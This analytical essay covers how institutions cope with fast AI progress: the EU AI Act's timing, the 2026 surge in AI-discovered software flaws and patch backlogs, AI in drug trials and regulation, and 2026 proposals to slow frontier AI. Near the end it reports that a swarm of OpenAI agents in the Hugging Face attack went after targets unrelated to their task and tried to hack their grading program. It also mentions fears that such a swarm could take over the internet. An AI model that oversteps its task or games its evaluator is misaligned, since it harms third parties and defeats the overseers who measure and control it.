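Bengio and colleagues call the legislator's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and the AI Act provides some evidence of both risks.

If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have been in force seven months before ChatGPT was released, and it would have had no chapter on general-purpose models. Because the negotiations were slow, the first version of the Act covered the most important AI products of its time.

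But a law passed quickly can be amended later. If the EU had started amending it the day ChatGPT came out and finished as fast as it did with the Omnibus, rules for general-purpose models would have been law by August 2023, a year earlier than they were. That timeline is optimistic, since negotiators needed 12 months after ChatGPT's release just to agree on those rules. Even so, the slow start probably did not bring the new chapter into force any sooner. It mainly spared companies from adapting to the original law and then to an amended one.

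Postponing the high-risk duties has a similar advantage. Without standards, every company would have had to interpret the Act's general terms for itself, which is easier for a large firm with many lawyers than for a small one. But people such as job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against biased software. Some will wait longer still, because the duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties. Only systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same, by August 2030.

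The extra time will help only if people use it to improve the rules. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Only one standard had been published about 14 months before the new deadline, so a second postponement is plausible.

The duties for general-purpose models started on time and are a more encouraging case. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and legal room for AI companies to cooperate on safety. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) argues that much of this had been European law since August 2025. At least some of the rules Amodei wants had therefore been in force for a year when he called for them.

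## Software security: finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

The EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models until 44 months after ChatGPT was released. Software maintainers have to respond to new problems within weeks, sometimes hours, and have well-established practices for doing so. Even this faster system came under strain in 2026, when AI began finding security flaws much faster than people could fix them.

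### From discovery to installation

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to do things like steal data or take control of a computer. When someone thinks they have found one, an expert has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless or already known. The finder then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a fix, called a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. The flaw usually gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in a public catalogue. Everyone who runs the program must then install the patch, and large organisations often test it on their own systems first.

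Whoever finds a software flaw customarily publishes the details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

AI has sped up the first of these steps most. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The later steps still take human time, which is scarce. Only an expert can check a difficult report, and only someone who knows a program well can safely change it. For open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, that person is often a volunteer.

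When reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, the lag grows. Suppose a group of maintainers can fix 80 flaws a week and hears about 100. After a year, 1,040 flaws are waiting, and a new report has to wait 13 weeks. If AI doubles the reports to 200 a week, 6,240 flaws are waiting after a year and the wait is 78 weeks. A parliament, by contrast, doesn't get slower merely because technology advances. Maintainers can soften the effect by fixing the most serious flaws first, if they can tell which ones those are.

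### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records published since January. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 records in the first eight months, about 7,200 a month, so the rate must have risen to about 16,000 a month in the autumn to reach 97,664 by mid-November.

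Microsoft released 1,413 patches in October 2026, according to Kovacs's *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026). A year earlier, it had released about 100 a month. The October total was higher than that for all of 2020, Microsoft's previous record year. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026) put the November batch at 1,093 and the total for the year at more than 5,100. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many vulnerabilities.

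VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total has grown, the number of exploited flaws has still roughly doubled, from about 670 (1.4% of the 2025 total) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,222). The share helps someone decide whether one particular patch is urgent, but the number matters more to a hospital that has to keep every attacker out.

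Both figures may understate the danger. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total grew partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to issue CVE records. If the extra records were mostly minor flaws that would once have gone unrecorded, they would have lowered the exploited share, so a steady share could hide a growing danger from the other flaws. Attacks also take time to appear. About two fifths of the year's records were less than eleven weeks old in mid-November, so the number of exploited flaws from 2026 will probably rise further.

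The count also depends on who is monitoring for attacks. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, free health-record software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded attacks on eight flaws, none of which appeared on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Decoys can't show how many real clinics attackers reached, but one day gives a clinic very little time to test and install a fix.

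Microsoft's figures are more encouraging. When the patches came out, attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the October flaws and one of the November flaws. If 1.4% had been exploited, there would have been about 20 in October and 15 in November. The comparison is imperfect because the 1.4% also includes attacks that begin after a patch is public. AI may be helping defenders more than attackers so far. A VulnCheck researcher thought so in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), which reported the firm's findings.

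### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Paganini, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase among the partners. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Most responses to the pacing problem try to speed up institutions, but Anthropic delayed access to the technology for everyone except the defenders.

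The roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Earlier in the year, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported that an older Claude model found 22 in two weeks, which seemed like a lot at the time.

By October, Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure covers only the partners surveyed, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. It exceeds the number of CVE records published worldwide in the year to mid-November, so many of these flaws can't have had their own record. A company can patch its own software without announcing every flaw.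 Some of the flaws may also remain unpatched, but outsiders can't tell how many.

Anthropic expected the head start to be short because other companies would soon develop similar models. Access also went first to organisations that could already afford good security. In October Anthropic widened access through three tiers for vetted security teams. In the tier for purely defensive work, its safeguards blocked 46 of 50 tasks on one cybersecurity test, while those in the next tier blocked none. Anthropic therefore has to judge which people to trust as well as which requests to allow.

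### What the public ledger shows about the backlog

Anthropic also uses Claude to scan open-source software and publishes the results in a ledger, where a code stands for each flaw until the details can safely come out. On the accompanying dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
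| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without a check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cited the review's counts of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

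The figure of 217 is too low as a count of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the review with the dashboard and found that 217 counts only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while maintainers had released patches for 629. The ledger understates the recent increase even more. VulnCheck stressed that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. But VulnCheck's own earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), shows that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at that time, so the number of patched flaws actually rose by 208. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so each has a reason to prefer its own count.

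The higher figure still leaves a large backlog. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to totals that Coopersmith copied to a security mailing list the next day (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

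This estimate is probably too pessimistic about the flaws already reported. In September the ledger listed only 2,096 reported flaws still open, so more than half of the 4,866 were added within the two months before the review. The customary 90 days had not run out for most of those. Maintainers also fix some flaws without telling anyone.

Many of the reports may not need a patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as confirmed even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Worthless reports still take time to check. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ending up with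 one minor flaw.

In other respects, 4,458 is an underestimate of the backlog. Most of the candidates have had no outside check. The 94% success rate among those checked doesn't necessarily apply to the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. The patches in the last row of the table protect people only once they are installed, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

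In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but at that point they had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

It is still unclear how dangerous the backlog is. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of those flaws. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. The flaws may be less useful to attackers than Anthropic's warnings suggested, though many are recent and the numbers are small.

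### The PHP emergency

Software flaws are usually reported privately and patched before they are made public, but a leak in October 2026 upset that order. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and had reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers shipped fixes on October 21 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

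Limiting access is a crude measure, and readers could not use those sites for a while. But operators can do it within minutes, without waiting for a patch, so it protects the sites while they have no other defence. It is a small example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The successful attacks confirm that unpatched sites were in real danger. The lack of reported mass attacks is good news, but it covers only five days, and the attacks on OpenEMR show that an official list can miss weeks of exploitation. Quick patching may have prevented a disaster, or attackers may have needed more time than people feared.

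PHP is also an unusually favourable case. Everyone in the industry knew it mattered, so developers and site owners dropped other work. A flaw in an obscure program that thousands of companies unknowingly use would hardly get the same attention.

### Overwhelmed or adapting?

Organisations with money and control over their own code seem to be adapting well. Microsoft released 14 times as many patches in October as in a typical month a year before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the same pattern at an AI company. Businesses used a tool that Anthropic released in the spring to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched using Mythos's findings. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers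 and coordinated disclosure. Microsoft's record doesn't prove that it is keeping up, because the number of flaws it has found but not yet fixed is unknown.

Volunteers are in a much worse position. By May, some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, which sends projects that sign up reports that no human has checked. This removes the queue for checking at Anthropic but passes the work to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up. KIberblick, by contrast, checks every finding from its own AI-assisted search before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, but this method may be too slow for 38,000 flaws.

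AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that these patches can introduce new flaws. As long as that is true, someone who knows the program has to review them, and that person's time was already the scarce resource.

Customs for disclosing flaws have changed faster than any law could. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, which spares its developers the private coordination. In January 2027, nine months after Glasswing began, Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can now find the same flaw themselves, because secrecy then protects users less. But it doesn't help developers fix flaws any faster, and if they can't write a patch within 30 days, the details may be published while their users are still exposed.

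The people who install patches face a similar choice between speed and care. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports warnings that the huge batches put extra strain on companies' security teams. If one patch in a thousand breaks something important, a team that installs 100 patches a month would face a breakage about every ten months. With 1,413 patches a month, it would face one about every three weeks, or more often if hurried staff skip the tests. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing what to patch first by evidence of attacks, exposure and the harm a break-in would do, rather than by a general severity score. This is sensible when attackers exploit so few flaws, but the OpenEMR attacks began too soon for a team that waits for evidence of attacks before patching.

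Hurried patching may already have caused at least one serious failure. The director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the US National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. In the same week, November 11 to 17, outages also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

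## New medicines: when slow institutions delay the benefits

A company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, usually after about a decade of trials in people, whereas a software patch can be installed the day it comes out. Even if AI soon finds many good treatments, patients will have to wait for them, so hopeful forecasts about medicine depend heavily on how quickly institutions act.

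Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known of these forecasts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre, could achieve in its first 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100.

### What intelligence can't speed up alone

Amodei argues that extra intelligence helps less when other things are scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot. He thinks the main limits in biology are the speed of the physical world, poor data and the complexity of living things. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and trials in people take years. The laws of physics set limits that nobody can get around, and rules and bureaucracy add further delays.

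Amodei still expects intelligence to help enormously. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, but doubts that it could make them a hundred times as fast, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes time.

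The CRISPR example is less helpful for the rest of his forecast. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, but the first medicine based on it won American approval only in December 2023, eleven years after the kind of discovery that AI is supposed to speed up.

### How long a new drug takes

Trials have three phases. The table combines average durations for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* with success rates for 2014–2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

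| Stage | Main question | Average time | Share that succeeds | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Does it work better than the alternative? | 3.3 years | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory review | Is the evidence good enough? | 1.3 years | 92% | 67 |

So a drug that enters trials takes about 10.5 years to reach the market, if it is one of the 6.7% that get there.

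Much of this time is spent finding patients. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an executive of the trial company IQVIA, gives an average enrolment time of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If each of three trials takes that long to fill, recruitment accounts for about four of the 10.5 years. Review takes 1.3 years, and the other five or so are spent treating and following patients, analysing results, and preparing the next trial. This division is rough because the figures come from different sets of drugs.

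Biology limits how short a trial's follow-up can be. Shaywitz points out in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster, so researchers must still wait to see whether a drug slows it. The gaps between trials are easier to shorten, but they grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. The median time for clinical development as a whole rose from 8.9 years to 10. That figure mostly describes drugs that entered trials around 2015, so it provides little evidence of what AI can do for drugs entering trials now.

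Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has become much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports a median review time of 26.6 months before October 1992 and 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to hire reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines. Some of the added speed may have reduced safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed their data.

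Even instant review would now save only about one of the roughly ten years it takes to develop a new medicine and get it approved. But regulators also influence the other nine, since they decide how many trials a company must run and what those trials have to show.

### Saving three years out of twelve

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, including trials. Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years and that trials and review take eight. If AI makes discovery four times as fast, cutting it to one year, the patient's wait falls by only a quarter, from twelve years to nine.

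*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a drug candidate for a lung disease, which usually takes four to five years. The drug, now called rentosertib, entered human trials in 2021 and is still in them.

For Amodei's forecast, it matters how many times researchers can go through the whole process, because doctors often learn what the next drug should do from how the last one worked in people:

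| Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Complete rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 0 |
| 1 year | 8 years | 9 years | 1 |
| 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 4 years | 5 years | 2 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 5 |

Companies can test many drugs at once, so AI might produce ten times as many new medicines in a single round of testing. But a century of medical progress involved many rounds, each building on the last. Amodei recognises this, and he assumes in his forecast that trials and approval will shrink to about a year and that "a few tries" will be enough.

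He thinks trials can become that short because most of today's drugs barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of patients a trial needs in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16 / d²

The number of patients a trial needs depends on d, the drug's effect divided by the spread between patients (the standard deviation). If d is 0.2, a trial needs 400 patients in each group, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If d is 0.8, it needs only 25 in each group. Hospitals that together enrol 50 patients a month would fill the first trial in 16 months and the second in one month.

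This is a good argument about recruitment, but a stronger effect doesn't shorten follow-up in a disease that develops over ten years. Small trials also miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 25 people has a 98% chance of including no such injury. Researchers would have to give it to 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

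The forecast therefore depends on AI finding drugs that work much better than today's, and on diseases where the benefit shows quickly.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

So far, AI seems to produce safer molecules but not more effective medicines. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In Phase II the success rate was about 40%, close to the industry's historical rate. That rate is higher than the 28% in the table above, but it is based on so few drugs that one or two more failures would remove the difference.

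Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a similar pattern at small drug companies. Programmes that used AI succeeded in Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for comparable programmes without it, but they did no better in Phase II. Too few had finished Phase III to compare.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase I mainly tests whether the body absorbs and tolerates the molecule. Phase II tests the theory that acting on a particular target in the disease will help the patient. AI has become good at designing molecules, but it doesn't yet reliably pick the right target. The Phase I advantage may also be partly due to selection. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes pursue well-understood biology,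 where safety problems are less likely anyway.

A higher success rate in Phase I helps less than one might expect. If the rate rises from 47% to 75% and nothing else changes, a new drug's overall chance of approval goes from 6.7% to 10.6%. But companies still have to take about seven drugs into Phase II for each one that reaches the market, and most of the money and patients go to Phases II and III. Doubling the Phase II success rate would cut the number of drugs needed to about three and a half.

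Shaywitz reports that he, Bender and others reviewed the field and found AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". He notes that databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Earlier breakthroughs such as genomics also failed to make the industry obviously more productive. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Researchers call this Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

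As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the agency should decide in early 2027. If it is approved, its claim to be the first would be disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes a clearer but disappointing test of AI's ability to choose a target, in which a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics had identified with AI never got past an early trial.

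Rentosertib is the most encouraging case because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs. Fewer than 20 patients received that dose, so the 98-millilitre figure could easily be too high. Insilico has registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients.

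Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. The results are meager for that much money, but most of the companies' drugs come from tools far weaker than the models of late 2026. This is evidence against claims that AI has already transformed medicine, but much weaker evidence about what a system able to do a biologist's whole job could achieve.

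### Preparing regulators for more drugs

In his 2026 essay, Amodei warns that agencies designed for a slower pace of discovery will "jam or overload" unless they reform, because he expects AI to greatly increase the number of drug candidates. He wants stricter rules for AI itself, but he worries more about delay than about too little scrutiny for the medicines it helps create. The warning may still be right, but his company would profit if AI proved useful in medicine.

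The strain would probably appear early in the process. Every drug that enters trials needs permission to start and volunteers to test it on, but only 72 in 1,000 reach final review. The FDA already acknowledges in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that its system for preparing applications to begin trials can't meet demand at scale. Companies often submit more data than necessary because they are unsure what the agency wants. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, companies take more than a year on average to get from their first meeting with the FDA to their final application.

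The FDA has started to change this. In June it published clearer requirements for Phase I. *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) says these can save companies 6 to 12 months. In September the agency opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and officials review each part as it arrives (FDA, 2026). Saving 6 to 12 months would cut the nine years in the example above to between eight and eight and a half.

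The FDA justifies these reforms partly by saying that Phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States but only nine months in China. This compares an American maximum with a typical Chinese figure, so the real gap is probably smaller. The agency also blames delays on ethics boards, hospital contracts and slow enrolment, which it can't fix by reviewing applications faster.

Final review may get shorter too. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a decision within one to two months. The European Commission proposed in April 2023 to cut the European Medicines Agency's standard assessment from 210 days to 180, but Parliament and the Council didn't reach a political deal on the wider package until December 2025, 32 months later.

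Alternatives to animal tests might save more, if they better predict what happens in people. A 2022 US law ended the requirement to test every drug on animals first, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out such tests for antibody drugs. The substitutes include computer models and organs-on-chips, small devices that grow human cells in conditions similar to those in the body. *Need for NAMs* supports the move away from animal tests with data on drug failures since 1963. Most of the failed drugs had passed animal tests, which is a good reason to doubt the tests but doesn't show that the replacements would have caught the failures.

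Amodei proposes that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that they could adopt a method as soon as it works. This is a sensible way to shorten the delay without lowering the standard, and regulators would lose little if the simulations fell short.

### What a faster answer can miss

The high failure rates are the best argument for caution. Only about 14% of the drugs that passed Phase I later won approval, compared with 51% of those that passed Phase II. Skipping Phase III would save more than three years, but about half of the new medicines would be ones that the full process rejects. Not all of these would be useless, since companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but many would be, and some would do harm.

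Regulators can also save time by accepting a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For example, tumour growth can stand in for survival. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reported in November that a new drug combination delayed the progression of lung cancer, but researchers don't yet know whether patients live longer. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* reports that Biogen's Alzheimer's drug diranersen reduced signs of tau, a protein linked to the disease, but the trial missed its main goal, which concerned patients' thinking and daily life.

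A drug can even improve a surrogate measure while harming patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. When researchers finally ran a large trial, two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients on those drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Amodei wants AI to help develop new surrogates, particularly for ageing and brain diseases, where the need is greatest because outcomes take longest to appear. But to show that an early signal predicts a later outcome, researchers have to observe both, so the first validation can't finish until the later outcome appears. Shaywitz adds that a company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, and suggests that public funders and disease foundations may have to pay for it.

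The FDA has granted accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints since 1992. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, examined 340 approvals from 2015 to 2022. The median development time was 4.9 years for drugs with accelerated approval and 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited programme. The programme may not account for the whole difference, since promising drugs are more likely to qualify for it.

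Companies must confirm a drug's benefit after accelerated approval, and the results have been mixed. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 of them. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but stayed on the market until 2023. Patients with no other treatment may reasonably accept such odds. The four years after the failed trial are much harder to defend, and a faster institution would have served patients better there too.

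### How the Covid-19 vaccines went so fast

The Covid-19 vaccines are Amodei's main example of fast approval. The first mRNA vaccines went from human trials to emergency authorisation in about nine months. Companies overlapped phases that normally follow one another, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as they arrived. None of this required smaller trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people, and of the 170 who caught Covid-19, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. The trial produced an answer quickly because the vaccine worked very well and infections were common, advantages that an Alzheimer's trial lacks.

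Amodei thinks approval of the Covid vaccines should have taken about two months. At that point nobody had tested whether the vaccines prevented disease, so regulators would have had to rely on evidence that they produced antibodies. Approving the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines on that basis would have been the right decision and would have saved many lives. But CureVac's mRNA vaccine also produced antibodies in early trials, and in 2021 it turned out to be only 48% effective.

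Slower trials would not have caught the rarest side effects. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used a different technology, caused dangerous blood clots in about four people per million. A trial would have needed roughly 750,000 vaccinated volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. American officials found the problem by monitoring vaccinated people. They paused the vaccine in April 2021, about six weeks after its first use, following six cases in nearly seven million doses.

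## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies proposed slowing AI development rather than speeding up institutions. If a law takes 36 months to pass, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 1,000-fold in that time at the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November update, or about 36-fold at the pace METR measured for 2019 to early 2025. Returning to the earlier pace would therefore help legislators about as much as passing the law in half the time.

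Supporters call this "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers build AI above a certain capability level, in one country or worldwide. Progress can continue under such a policy, whereas a pause would temporarily stop it.

### From disclosure to a slowdown

Dario Amodei changed his position considerably during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay on AI's dangers, he argued that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was untenable, because others would build it if one company or country didn't. He thought democracies could slow down slightly at most, if they denied advanced chips to autocracies.

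In his June essay on policy, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, a very slow character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic had until then mostly supported disclosure laws, since nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them. He now wanted independent testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The proposal addressed safety at release and would not limit how fast companies could train models.

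Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, also at Anthropic, went further that month and argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, more than for an immediate slowdown.

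OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in early September and expected companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, though this timeline is a guess about capabilities nobody has measured.

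Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. The models of the time could barely act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about deception or cyberattacks. Today's models provide plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well. This is a good answer to people who ask what a slowdown is for, but the benefit would depend on how fast safety research goes, which is even harder to forecast than capability.

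Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democratic governments and companies would agree on limits, and finally the United States would seek an understanding with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord recommended that the whole industry take measures similar to the plan's first step.

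### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. He still rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises the principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
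- The government or licensed testers examine the models, with the power to block training inside the company as well as release.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
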